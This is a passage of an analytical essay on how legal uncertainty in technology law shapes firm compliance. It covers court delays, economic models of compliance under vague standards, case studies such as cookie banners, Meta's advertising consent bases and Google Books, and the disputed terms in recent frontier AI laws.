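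The American figures have a bigger flaw, because they count years before the technology existed as time the courts took. In four of the copyright disputes, the product arrived after the act began to apply. Counting from the product's arrival in those four lowers the American median from 43 years and three months to 34 years and seven months, and raises the share settled within ten years from 13 to 21 percent, which is still very slow. The adjusted median is also weakly supported, because only two disputes were still under observation at that age.

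### What goes with speed and with delay

The features below come from cases whose outcomes were already known, which makes it easy to find a pattern. They also tend to occur together, so 34 disputes are too few to tell how much each one matters.

A direct action avoids the longest part of the EU wait, the years before a national court sends a question to Luxembourg. ByteDance, which also had the expedited procedure, got its first judgment ten months after its designation, but the appeal has since taken up much of the time saved. This route is better for a firm that wants a first ruling quickly, but firms can't yet count on it to bring a final ruling more than about a year sooner.

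Expedited review has a mixed record of settling disputed terms. The very fast American cases concerned whether laws were valid, and they left the terms undefined. The exception is the dispute about the FCC's power over telephone pricing, where a deadline for the regulator and a direct route to an appeals court led to a final ruling on the law's meaning in under three years.

Private lawsuits give courts cases in which to interpret a law's disputed terms, as they did for the Illinois biometrics law, but they do not ensure that those terms get settled. Section 230 and the DMCA have been litigated for decades, and the Supreme Court has not interpreted the disputed terms of either.

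Large potential damages can lead a company either to keep litigating or to settle. When a law sets a fixed award for each scan or text message and thousands of people have claims, a company that expects more such suits has a reason to fight until a top court rules, because settling one case doesn't end the others. When one case covers all the potential damages, the defendant may prefer to settle, as Anthropic did over pirated books before any appeals court could review the ruling on training. The three DMCA disputes also ended in settlements.

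Delay seems to depend more on how long the enforcer takes and whether anyone can challenge its decision directly than on whether the enforcer is public. Relying on one public enforcer tends to go with delay because every case waits for its decision, as WhatsApp's did for 32 months. The Digital Markets Act also relies mainly on one public enforcer, the Commission, but the Commission designated the first gatekeepers within about four months of the act beginning to apply, and the firms could sue at once.

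Deference to agencies also delayed final answers in the United States, because an agency's reading of a statute could stand for years without any court deciding what the statute meant. *Loper Bright* ended that deference for federal statutes in 2024. The older American cases are therefore a less reliable guide to new federal laws, despite their number, but it is too early to tell whether final answers will now come sooner.

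## Why unclear law can make firms do too much or too little

A firm covered by a new EU technology law may wait five to seven years for the Court of Justice to settle a disputed term, and an American firm may wait far longer. Meanwhile, both firms have to decide how much to spend on compliance without knowing what a court will require.

Craswell and Calfee argued in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) that doubt about what a law requires can make firms either cautious or careless. They set out the mathematics in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, and returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

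### A website that has to guess

Suppose a law requires websites to take "appropriate" steps to keep children away from adult material. A website can ask visitors for their date of birth at almost no cost, estimate their age from a photo for €4 million, or check their identity documents for €7 million. Its lawyers are sure no court will accept dates of birth. They think there is a 70 percent chance that a court will accept photos and a 30 percent chance that it will require documents. The penalty for falling short is €20 million.

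If the law were clear and the regulator pursued every breach, the firm would do exactly what the law required, because even checking documents costs less than the penalty. Under an unclear law, the expected cost of each option also includes the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

| Age check | Cost (€m) | Chance that a court finds it inadequate | Expected total if the regulator pursues every breach (€m) | Expected total if it pursues one in five (€m) |
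|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 0 | 100% | 20 | 4 |
| Photo | 4 | 30% | 10 | 5.2 |
| Documents | 7 | 0% | 7 | 7 |

If the regulator pursues every breach, the firm checks documents even though a court would probably accept photos, because saving €3 million is not worth a 30 percent chance of losing €20 million. If the regulator pursues one breach in five, the firm asks for dates of birth, although its lawyers know this is illegal. The firm uses photos only if the regulator pursues between about 29 and 50 percent of breaches.

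### The general model

Calfee and Craswell replace the three options with a continuous scale. A firm chooses x, the amount of some harmful activity, so a higher x means less care. The firm gains B(x) and other people lose L(x). At the best level for society, x*, a little more activity would gain the firm exactly as much as it would cost everyone else. F(x) is the chance that a court will draw the line below x, in which case the firm pays for all the harm. The firm therefore expects to end up with:

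P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x)

If the firm is at x*, a little more activity changes this amount at the rate:

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) is the extra harm that the firm expects not to pay for, which encourages too little care. F′(x*)L(x*) is the added risk of having to pay for all the harm, which encourages too much. The firm does too little to comply if the first term is larger, and too much if the second is larger.

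Unclear law can make firms take too much or too little care even when courts are unbiased. Calfee and Craswell analyzed a case in which a court is as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Firms took too much care if a fair amount of harm remained at the best level of care, and too little if almost none remained. Firms that dislike risk lean further towards too much care.

The website's choice depends heavily on the penalty for a narrow miss. It pays €20 million whether it falls one step short or two. If it instead paid €8 million for each step it fell short, and the regulator pursued every breach, the expected totals would be €10.4 million for dates of birth, €6.4 million for photos and €7 million for documents, so it would use photos. Calfee and Craswell found that if firms pay only for the harm that compliance would have prevented, uncertainty can still make them do too little, but not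 too much.

Their model also casts doubt on a traditional recommendation, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, that less likely punishments should be heavier. If the regulator pursues one breach in five, the usual formula multiplies the penalty by five, to €100 million. The website's expected totals then return to 20, 10 and 7, so it checks documents. A penalty between about €29 million and €50 million would lead it to use photos instead.

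Tightening the law can lead a firm to do less. Suppose the regulator pursues one breach in four and there is a 10 percent chance that a court will insist on documents. The expected total cost is then €4.5 million for photos and €5 million for dates of birth, so the firm uses photos. If a stricter law raises that chance to 30 percent, the total for photos rises to €5.5 million, and the firm switches to asking for dates of birth. Calfee and Craswell noticed that the same thing can happen in their general model and called it paradoxical.

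A regulator with a small budget may go after the worst breaches because they are easier to prove and bring in more money, as Baker and Raskolnikov explain in a summary of their research for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017). This can help, because photos become the cheapest option if the regulator pursues every site that relies on dates of birth but only one in five of the inadequate sites that use photos.

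### Delay, size and the choice of cases

A fine deters a firm less if it is due many years from now. If the website discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a €20 million fine due in seven years is worth about €10.3 million today. Even if the website is certain to have to pay, it will check documents only if the fine is due in less than about seven years. It will use photos if the fine is due in seven to 13 years, and ask for dates of birth if it is due later than that. If there is only an even chance of pursuit, a seven-year delay is enough for the website to ask only for dates of birth.

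Delay has less effect if the penalty grows while the firm waits, as White Castle's potential damages did with every fingerprint scan in Illinois.

Many technology laws set the maximum fine as a percentage of a firm's sales. At 4 percent, a firm with €500 million in sales would pay at most €20 million. A firm with €5 billion in sales would face up to €200 million, and it would check documents even if the regulator pursued only one breach in five. A firm with €50 million in sales would face up to €2 million, and it would ask for dates of birth even if it were certain to pay, since the fine is less than the cost of checking documents. This difference depends on compliance having a fixed cost, such as writing software. If the cost grows in proportion to sales, as the fine does, large and small firms make the same choice.

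Size also affects how much a firm wants a clear answer. A website that is certain the regulator will pursue it spends €7 million under the unclear law. A clear law would cost it either €4 million or €7 million, with an average of €4.9 million, so it would gain €2.1 million on average from an early ruling. If the regulator pursues only one breach in five, the website expects to lose €4 million whatever the court decides, so it gains nothing from an early ruling. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, find it unsurprising that large, well-advised companies lobby for clearer standards and will even accept less favourable rules to get them. In their analysis, though, risk-neutral firms gain from legal uncertainty if they act only after a cautious regulator has approved their plans.

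A firm that settles its weak cases and fights its strong ones can also influence how strictly the court interprets the law. If this strategy lowers the chance of a strict ruling from 30 to 10 percent, the expected total for photos falls from €10 million to €6 million, and the website no longer checks documents. Settling can protect a favorable ruling from appeal, as Anthropic's settlement over pirated books did.

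### Rules and standards

Legislators could remove some of the guesswork by writing more specific laws. The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow calls a law a rule if officials settle its content before people act, and a standard if a judge does so afterwards. A rule might list the chemicals that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard would forbid the release of "hazardous" chemicals and leave judges to decide later which ones qualify.

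Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more for firms to interpret and courts to apply. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), he concluded that rules are better for conduct that happens often. For example, many dry cleaners dispose of the same fluids, so it is cheaper for the government to study the fluids once than for every shop to guess. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, the study may cost more than it saves.

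Kaplow argues that a precedent partly turns a standard into a rule, and questions whether one is worth waiting for. Firms may go without guidance for decades after lawyers first notice an important question, and the court that answers it may know little more than the legislators did, because it has seen only one case or a few. Kaplow also argues that legislators can revise rules that go out of date, as they do with tax codes. The history of technology law is less encouraging, since Congress never updated its 1991 definition of an autodialer before the Supreme Court interpreted it.

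Kaplow is concerned with how well people can predict the outcome, whatever the law's wording. If everyone knows that judges are likely to rely on a particular government study, a vague ban works almost like a list of what is banned. Official guidance can therefore reduce doubt long before a court rules, if firms expect judges to follow it. American firms have had less reason to expect this since *Loper Bright*.

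### When firms' habits become the law

In Calfee and Craswell's model, firms can only guess what standard a court will set. Other scholars argue that what firms do while they wait for the ruling helps determine that standard.

Congress banned discrimination at work in the Civil Rights Act but did not define it. In 1992 the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that employers had to work out the meaning themselves, according to *Organizations and Law* from the podcast Talking About Organizations. Edelman expected employers to do this when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures and is weakly enforced. Employers respond with visible structures, such as a new office or post, and if a structure survives a legal challenge, other employers are likely to copy it.

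In 1999 Edelman and two co-authors examined internal grievance procedures. Employers believed that having a procedure would protect them in court, whether or not it reduced discrimination. Judges sometimes came to accept the procedures as evidence of reasonable effort, but they could also reject them and rule against the employer. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec finds similar incentives in environmental, securities and health care law, where firms can reduce or escape liability by showing that they have "effective" compliance structures. Krawiec argues that there is little evidence that these structures prevent misconduct.

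Weak enforcement can make it worthwhile for a firm to adopt measures that a court may well reject. Suppose the firm in the website example can spend €1 million to appoint a child-safety officer and publish a policy, while still asking only for dates of birth. If the regulator pursues every breach, this is the cheapest choice only if a court is more than 70 percent likely to accept it. If the regulator pursues one breach in five, anything above 25 percent is enough. As more websites do the same, judges may come to see it as normal practice and become more likely to accept it.

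Cautious habits can also become law, as Gibson (2007) described for copyright in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*. A documentary maker who wants to show a copyrighted photograph may have a good fair use defence, but the film's insurer and distributor don't want a lawsuit, so the film-maker buys a licence, and others do the same. When a judge later considers how such uses affect the owner's market, there is a market in licences for that use, which weakens the defence. Gibson (2020), in *Rights Accretion Redux*, gives the example of a defence whose chance of success falls from 80 percent to 20 percent in a few years. Uses that once seemed safe then become doubtful, and people start to buy licences for those too.

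In 2020, Gibson thought the 2007 article had put too much weight on risk aversion. Even a firm that does not mind risk may prefer a licence, because a court can halt its project, damages can far exceed the licence fee, and a win costs a lot in legal fees and also benefits rivals that paid nothing. Gibson had also doubted that users could organise, but documentary makers agreed on a statement of best practices in 2005 and persuaded insurers to accept it.

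Some scholars argue that fair use is more predictable than Gibson assumes. In one study that Gibson discusses, a defendant with particularly favourable facts had an 87 percent chance of winning. Gibson thinks that still leaves enough doubt to make a licence sensible, and as a consultant has advised clients to buy one even when confident of winning. Courts can also interrupt the process, as the Second Circuit did in 2006 when it held that owners cannot close off transformative uses simply by selling licences for them. In *Risk Taking and Rights Balancing in Intellectual Property Law*, Asay (2019) considers whether firms that take legal risks counterbalance the cautious ones.

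The same argument is under way over AI training. Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost licence fees, and the Copyright Alliance wants Judge Stein to count them. If Gibson is right, each licence a cautious developer buys slightly strengthens the copyright owners' case.

### Do firms calculate like this?

Firms may not make decisions the way Calfee and Craswell assume. A lawyer can rarely put a reliable number on the chance of a strict ruling, yet a small difference in that chance can change the model's answer. If enforcement is certain, the website uses photos when the chance is 14 percent and checks documents when it is 16 percent. The people making decisions within a firm also have different interests. An in-house lawyer may get the blame for a fine and no credit for the money saved, while a product manager with a quarterly target may care more about the savings than the fine.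 People may also react differently to doubt about what the law means and doubt about whether anyone will enforce it, although the model just multiplies the two probabilities.

Defenders of the model can reply that firms don't have to do the calculations, as long as they respond to changes in risk roughly as if they had. This can be tested by checking, for example, whether firms take more care after a regulator fines a competitor, and whether they cut back or do more to match what a court requires once it rules.

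If Edelman is right, we would expect firms with very different legal exposure to set up similar offices and policies, and to keep them after the ruling. The best evidence for Gibson's argument would be that licences spread before any court required them, and that judges then cited those licences when ruling for owners.

To tell Edelman's account from Calfee and Craswell's, researchers have to measure conduct, such as how much data a firm collects or how many children get past an age check. Counting compliance officers and published policies would not be enough, because a calculating firm would also adopt these if they were cheap and it expected courts to accept them. Researchers also have to compare firms that face the same unclear term but different chances of enforcement. The GDPR allows this comparison because each member state has its own regulator.

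## What firms did while the law was unclear

Firms have responded to unclear technology laws in five main ways. Some do more than a court would probably require, and some adopt measures that look like compliance but change little. Others go ahead with the disputed practice and argue about it later, keep a product out of places where they are worried about the law, or lobby for new wording. A large firm may do several of these at once.

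Cookie banners, which ask website visitors for permission to track them, are useful for studying why firms made these choices. Websites across the EU need consent under the same GDPR wording but answer to different national regulators, and researchers can check what a site does without its cooperation.

### Cookie banners

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 of the 10,000 most visited British websites in September 2019, 16 months after the GDPR began to apply. All of them used consent-banner software from one of five leading suppliers. Only 11.8 percent met the paper's three conditions: visitors consented by a clear act such as a click, could refuse in as few clicks as they could accept, and found no optional boxes already ticked.

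Many of the failures had nothing to do with unclear law. The GDPR's preamble rules out pre-ticked boxes, yet 56 percent of the sites used them. A larger share, 87 percent, made refusing harder than accepting. Regulators have disagreed about how equal the two options must be, and that uncertainty may explain part of the difference between the two figures.

Firms had a motive to leave the "reject all" button off the first page of their consent notices. In an experiment for the same paper, 40 people in the United States installed a browser extension that inserted consent notices into the pages they visited. Removing the button from the first page raised the chance of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Most of the participants were students, so the effect may be larger or smaller among other people.

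*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries to track changes over six years. Among the 2,479 sites that showed a banner throughout, the share that let visitors refuse cookies rose from 2.9 percent in September 2018 to 30.7 percent in September 2024. The test was lenient, since a reject button on any page of the banner counted. The software also missed about half of the banners that a person could find, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

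The French figures suggest that fines moved firms more than recommendations did. France's regulator, the CNIL, published recommendations on cookies in January 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to follow them. The number of websites offering a way to refuse cookies did not jump after either date. At the end of 2021 the CNIL fined Google and Meta for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. By March 2022, 16 percent more French websites offered a way to refuse, and another 22 percent did so by September. One of the paper's co-authors works for the CNIL, but the archived pages are public, so others can repeat the count.

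Across countries, compliance correlated more strongly with published guidance (0.62) than with the number of enforcement cases (0.42). This seems to contradict the French history, but the correlations can't show whether regulators improved the banners or whether public concern about privacy may have led to both busier regulators and better banners. In Slovakia, which had no recorded cases and no guidance, 43 percent of banners offered a way to refuse by 2024, perhaps because Slovak sites copied foreign ones.

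The French jump fits Calfee and Craswell's account, because punishment became more likely while the wording of the law stayed the same. Complaints had a similar effect. In May 2021 the campaign group noyb challenged 500 sites that used one supplier's software, and 42 percent of them had fixed the problem by August.

Other findings fit Edelman's account, in which organisations adopt visible structures whether or not these change anything. According to Dimova and colleagues, the share of websites using a specialist supplier's consent software rose from 12 to 40 percent in six years. But sites that bought this software could still be in breach, because many did not offer a way to refuse. That option was available on 55 percent of sites using the most popular product, 13 percent of sites using another supplier's product, and 27 percent of sites that had built their own banners.

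Compliance was no better after visitors had responded to the consent banner. *Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (2024) found that 22.7 percent of the leading sites it examined handled cookies and the withdrawal of consent without a likely breach. It also tested 251 sites that used consent software and let people withdraw, and nearly half either kept a record of consent after withdrawal or failed to tell the outside companies that had received the consent. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) cites studies in which many sites went on collecting data after an explicit refusal.

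Krämer's *EU Data Protection Law in Action* describes a study of 585,000 German privacy policies, which on average tripled in length after the GDPR without becoming clearly easier to read. Another study found that third-party tracking in mobile apps hardly changed. Regulators can easily check whether firms published the additional information the law required, but checking what an app sends to advertisers takes much more work.

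### Meta's changing legal grounds

Meta needed a legal basis for personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram, its core business. It kept running the ads and claimed a new basis whenever a regulator or court rejected the last one.

| Meta's justification | In use | What prompted the next change | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the user | May 2018 – Apr 2023 | Irish decisions of Dec 2022 | 4 years 10 months |
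| Legitimate interests | Apr – Nov 2023 | Court of Justice ruling of July 2023, then a regulatory ban | 7 months |
| Consent, or pay for no ads | Nov 2023 – Nov 2024 | Further demands from EU regulators | 12 months |
| The same, plus a "less personalized" free option | Nov 2024 – Jan 2026 | European Commission decision of Apr 2025 | 14 months |
| A revised choice between full and limited personalisation | Since Jan 2026 | – | – |

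Shortly before the GDPR began to apply, Meta rewrote its terms so that it could treat personalised advertising as part of its contract with users (law firm Simmons & Simmons, *A busy start to the year for the Irish Data Protection Commission*, 2023). An Austrian user and a Belgian user complained on the day the regulation took effect (SCL, *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta Ireland nearly €400 million*, 2023).

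In its draft decisions, the Irish regulator accepted the contract argument. Ten other authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) told the Irish regulator to find more breaches and raise the fines. The Irish regulator had proposed €36 million for Facebook and €23 million for Instagram, and the final total was €390 million, according to RTÉ's *Facebook and Instagram fined €390m by Irish data watchdog*. Meta had three months to comply.

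On 5 April 2023, after nearly five years of complaints and investigation, Meta switched its legal basis to legitimate interests but changed very little of its practice. Meta (2023) told advertisers that the switch would not affect how they or users experienced its products, though users would get some new options over their data.

The Court of Justice rejected that ground too, on 4 July. Ten days later Norway's regulator banned the advertising in Norway for three months unless Meta asked users for consent. The regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board for a ban across the European Economic Area, and the board agreed on 27 October. EDPB (2023) also found that Meta had still not complied with the decisions of December 2022.

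Three days after the board's decision, Meta announced that Europeans could either accept personalised advertising or pay a monthly fee of €9.99 on the web or €12.99 on a phone to see no ads. Meta's *Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in Europe* (2023) claims that the Court had "expressly recognised" a subscription as a valid way to obtain consent. This overstates the judgment. The Court had said that people who refuse consent must get an equivalent service, if necessary for an appropriate fee, but it had not considered Meta's price or whether paying could be the only alternative to tracking.

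In November 2024 Meta cut the price of its ad-free subscription by 40 percent and added a free option that uses less data but includes some ads people can't skip. It said regulators' demands went beyond the law. On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined it €200 million under the Digital Markets Act for the original choice between paying and accepting personalised ads, Euronews (2026) reports. The act requires gatekeepers to offer a less personalised but equivalent service to people who refuse to let them combine their data, as SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) explains.

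Meta promised further changes for January 2026. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes this as the first time Meta's social networks would offer such a choice. It came seven and a half years after the first complaints. *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, disputes that the choice is effective. It objects that users can still choose between paying and seeing ads before they learn that a less personalised option exists, and that the ad breaks make that option worse. BEUC helped organise complaints against Meta and is hardly neutral, but anyone with an account can check these points. The Commission was still examining the new design in March 2026, according to *Meta's refined 'pay or consent' model still falls short* (Crofts, 2026).

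The two fines total €590 million, about a day and a half of Meta's 2024 revenue, which Euronews put at €150 billion. Meta hasn't conceded either fine. *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (MLex, 2025) reports Meta's argument that the Commission misread the earlier EU judgment. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes a separate challenge to the board's opinion on "consent or pay".

Meta says it acted in good faith, since regulators disagreed with each other until December 2022 and no court had ruled. That is a fair defence for the contract period, because Meta's lead regulator had agreed with the company. It is much weaker for the four months after July 2023, because the Court had already rejected legitimate interests. Outsiders don't know how much money Meta earned from the delays, because they don't know how many users would have said no if Meta had simply asked them in 2018.

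### Book scanning and takedown notices

Google also went ahead before the law was clear, and won. In December 2004 it announced that it would scan the collections of several large libraries, including books still in copyright, so that people could search them. No court had decided whether copying whole books for a search index was fair use. Google paused its scanning of copyrighted books in August 2005 to let publishers opt out. The Authors Guild sued in September, and Google then resumed scanning those books.

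Google had scanned more than 20 million books by 2013. The Second Circuit ruled in its favor in October 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2016, more than 11 years after Google announced the project. An earlier loss could have been extremely expensive, since copyright damages add up with each work.

Google limited that risk by showing searchers only snippets of a few lines from books in copyright and permanently blocking one snippet on every page and one page in every ten. The Second Circuit relied on these limits when it held that the snippets did not replace the books. Microsoft was more cautious with a rival service, scanning only books that were out of copyright or whose publishers had agreed. It closed the service, which had about 750,000 books, in May 2008. Microsoft gave commercial reasons for the closure, so copyright caution was at most a partial cause.

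Companies that host or link to other people's material have usually been cautious. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) questioned roughly three dozen online services and examined a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests from more than 108 million, almost all of them asking Google to remove search results. In 4.2 percent of requests, the material did not match the work the sender claimed to own. Another 28.4 percent had features that raised doubts, such as a possible fair use. Some services admitted removing material even when they doubted the notice, because they feared losing the safe harbour.

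Google refuses some of the bad requests in the sample, so the share of wrongful removals is probably lower than the share of bad requests. On its own, the sample is also little evidence of the effect of legal uncertainty, because hosts would lean towards removal even if every term in the DMCA were clear. Removing one link costs a host almost nothing, while keeping it can expose the host to heavy damages.

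Some large services did more than the statute required. In 2007, the year Viacom sued it, YouTube introduced Content ID, which scans uploads for matches with copyrighted works. The system helped YouTube improve its relations with copyright owners, who could earn money from a matching video instead of removing it. Few smaller rivals could afford to build a similar system.

### Dialers and face scans

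Private lawsuits with fixed damages led companies to redesign products around disputed definitions. While courts disagreed about what counted as an autodialer, the software company LiveVox sold debt collectors a system that would not place a call until an employee clicked to approve it. A different employee could speak to the customer. In 2016 a federal judge in Florida accepted that the system was not an autodialer, because a person started each call.

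The people called received much the same call as before. The extra clicking protected companies legally, and after the Supreme Court's narrow reading in 2021, most companies that dial from lists no longer needed it for that protection. Other companies paid settlements. Capital One and three collection agencies agreed in 2014 to pay about $75 million to settle claims over automated calls to mobile phones, and the bank changed its calling systems to screen out people who had not consented.

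In Illinois, Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle claims that it had scanned faces in users' photos without written consent. A judge approved the settlement in February 2021. That November, Facebook shut down its face recognition feature worldwide and said it would delete more than a billion face templates, explaining that regulators had yet to provide clear rules. The timing suggests that the Illinois suit contributed to the decision, but Facebook also faced criticism over face recognition in many other places.

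Some companies withheld products or features from certain states. Sony did not sell Aibo, a robot dog that recognises faces, in Illinois. In 2018 Google left both Illinois and Texas out of a feature that matched selfies to paintings. Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas biometric law, so the threat of class actions can't fully explain that choice.

American newspapers reacted the same way to the GDPR. The *Los Angeles Times* and *Chicago Tribune* blocked European visitors on the day it took effect, and Nieman Lab reported two months later that more than 1,000 US news sites were still unavailable in Europe. Local newspapers earn almost nothing from European readers, so blocking them cost less than a day of legal advice.

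Firms also tried to change the Illinois law. In 2016 the state senator who had sponsored it proposed an amendment to exclude scans of photographs, the central issue in Facebook's case. Facebook welcomed the proposal, which would have helped a few technology companies, but privacy groups protested and the senator soon put it on hold. Legislators limited the damages only in 2024, after the White Castle ruling had shown that a restaurant chain could owe billions. Employers across the state supported that change.

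### Which firms chose which response

| Response | Examples | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Doing more than required | Hosts that remove material on any notice | High damages per item, and each item is worth little to the firm |
| Looking compliant | Banners with no way to refuse, longer privacy policies | Weak enforcement, a profitable practice, and cheap visible measures |
| Going ahead and litigating later | Meta's advertising, Google's book scanning | The practice is central to the business, and penalties come late |
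| Staying away | US newspapers in Europe, Aibo in Illinois | The place brings in few sales and is easy to block |
| Lobbying for amendment | The Illinois proposals of 2016 and 2024 | High costs shared by many firms, often after an adverse ruling |

These conditions come from well-known cases, and nobody has tested them on a random sample of firms. How important the disputed practice is to the firm seems to matter most. Facebook could do without face recognition in photos and gave it up nine months after a judge approved the Illinois settlement, but it defended personalised advertising through five versions.

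Size matters less than one might expect in a firm's decision to go ahead. Aereo and Ross Intelligence were small, and both built their products before the courts had ruled. They had no other product, so waiting would have left them without a business. Size did affect how long a firm could keep litigating. Google could pay lawyers for a decade, whereas Ross closed more than five years before its appeal ended.

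Firms can become more or less cautious depending on how likely enforcement is. Frequent penalties made hosts and call centres more cautious, while a long wait for any penalty made it easier for websites and Meta to carry on. If a regulator publishes good guidance but never enforces it, firms may therefore respond mostly by lengthening their privacy policies.

### Was it the uncertainty or the rule?

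Firms also changed what they built and funded after 2018, but the GDPR brought new duties, higher fines and new legal uncertainty on the same day. Studies that compare the periods before and after it mostly measure the combined effect of all three.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that launches of new apps fell by half. They estimate that the loss of apps eventually reduced the value consumers got from the market by about a third.

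Some of those apps may have left because they could not operate lawfully under any reading of the GDPR, which is an effect of the rule itself. Others may have left because their hobbyist developers could not tell what the law required. The study can't separate these two groups. Google was also removing large numbers of low-quality apps in this period, and because its store is worldwide, there is no obvious group of unaffected apps to use as a comparison.

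Jia, Jin and Wagman used American start-ups as a comparison in their 2018 working paper on the GDPR and venture investment. Relative to the United States, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6 percent. The comparison strengthens the design, but the data cover only the first few months, so they can't distinguish investors who were waiting for clarity from those who had decided that the new duties made start-ups less profitable.

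Evidence on web technology suppliers comes closer to isolating the effect of legal uncertainty. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside companies that supplied their tools for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. Just after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, because sites were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google or Facebook.

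Most of this had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer among advertising suppliers. The wording of the law did not change in those seven months, and no court clarified it. A drop in suppliers caused by the rule itself should have lasted, so the most likely explanation is that sites were unsure how strictly regulators would act, cut back as a precaution, and relaxed when few fines came.

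A court ruling offers another way to separate the two, because it can remove doubt without changing the statute. In August 2008 the Second Circuit held that the cable company Cablevision could store recordings on its own servers for customers without directly infringing copyright. *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies* (Lerner, 2011) compared investment in American and European cloud companies before and after the ruling. Lerner estimated that the ruling led to between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra American investment over two and a half years.

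The financial crisis began within weeks of the decision and may have affected the two regions differently. The ruling also both clarified the law and favoured the cloud companies. Lerner and Greg Rafert later studied France and Germany, where courts had ruled against similar recording services, and found that investment in cloud companies fell. Those rulings also clarified the law, so investors seem to have cared more about who won than about whether the law was clear.

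## Disputed terms in the frontier AI laws, and the first cases

The laws covering developers of the most capable AI models have begun to apply and regulators have started asking questions, but no court has interpreted the laws' central terms. Website operators were in roughly the same position after May 2018. Four laws matter most, one from the EU and three from US states.

### The laws in December 2026

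EU legislators adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before that date. Every provider must document its model, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

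The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can restrict a model or order it off the market.

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how they find and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

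New York replaced most of its law, the RAISE Act, before it took effect. The new version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law. The governor of Illinois signed a third law on 6 July 2026, and Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit.

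| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | 2 Aug 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 Jan 2028 |
| Training computation that brings a model under the strictest rules | More than 10^25 operations (a presumption) | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
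| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |

The heaviest state duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state figures come mainly from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The firm expects a compliance programme built for California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois.

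The state laws let developers decide much of what they must do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In Kaplow's terms, each developer writes its own rule under a loose public standard, so a court may have to interpret both the statute and the developer's document.

### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

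The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

A provider that wants a short list of risks can stress the word "specific" and argue that a risk counts only if weaker models could not cause it. Spam and biased hiring advice would then not count. A regulator can instead stress the list of effects and argue that any serious harm counts if a very capable and widely used model spreads it. The choice between these readings determines how many risks a provider has to test for.

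The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to these duties that independent experts drafted in 2025, names four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or similar weapons. Signatories must also look for other risks, so the code does not set a complete list.

Providers may also dispute whether a model belongs in the category. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The owner of a two-year-old model could therefore argue that the model has fallen behind. The act lets a provider "exceptionally" avoid this classification with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", but does not specify how strong those arguments must be. ByteDance litigated almost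 the same question under the Digital Markets Act, and the General Court sided with the Commission.

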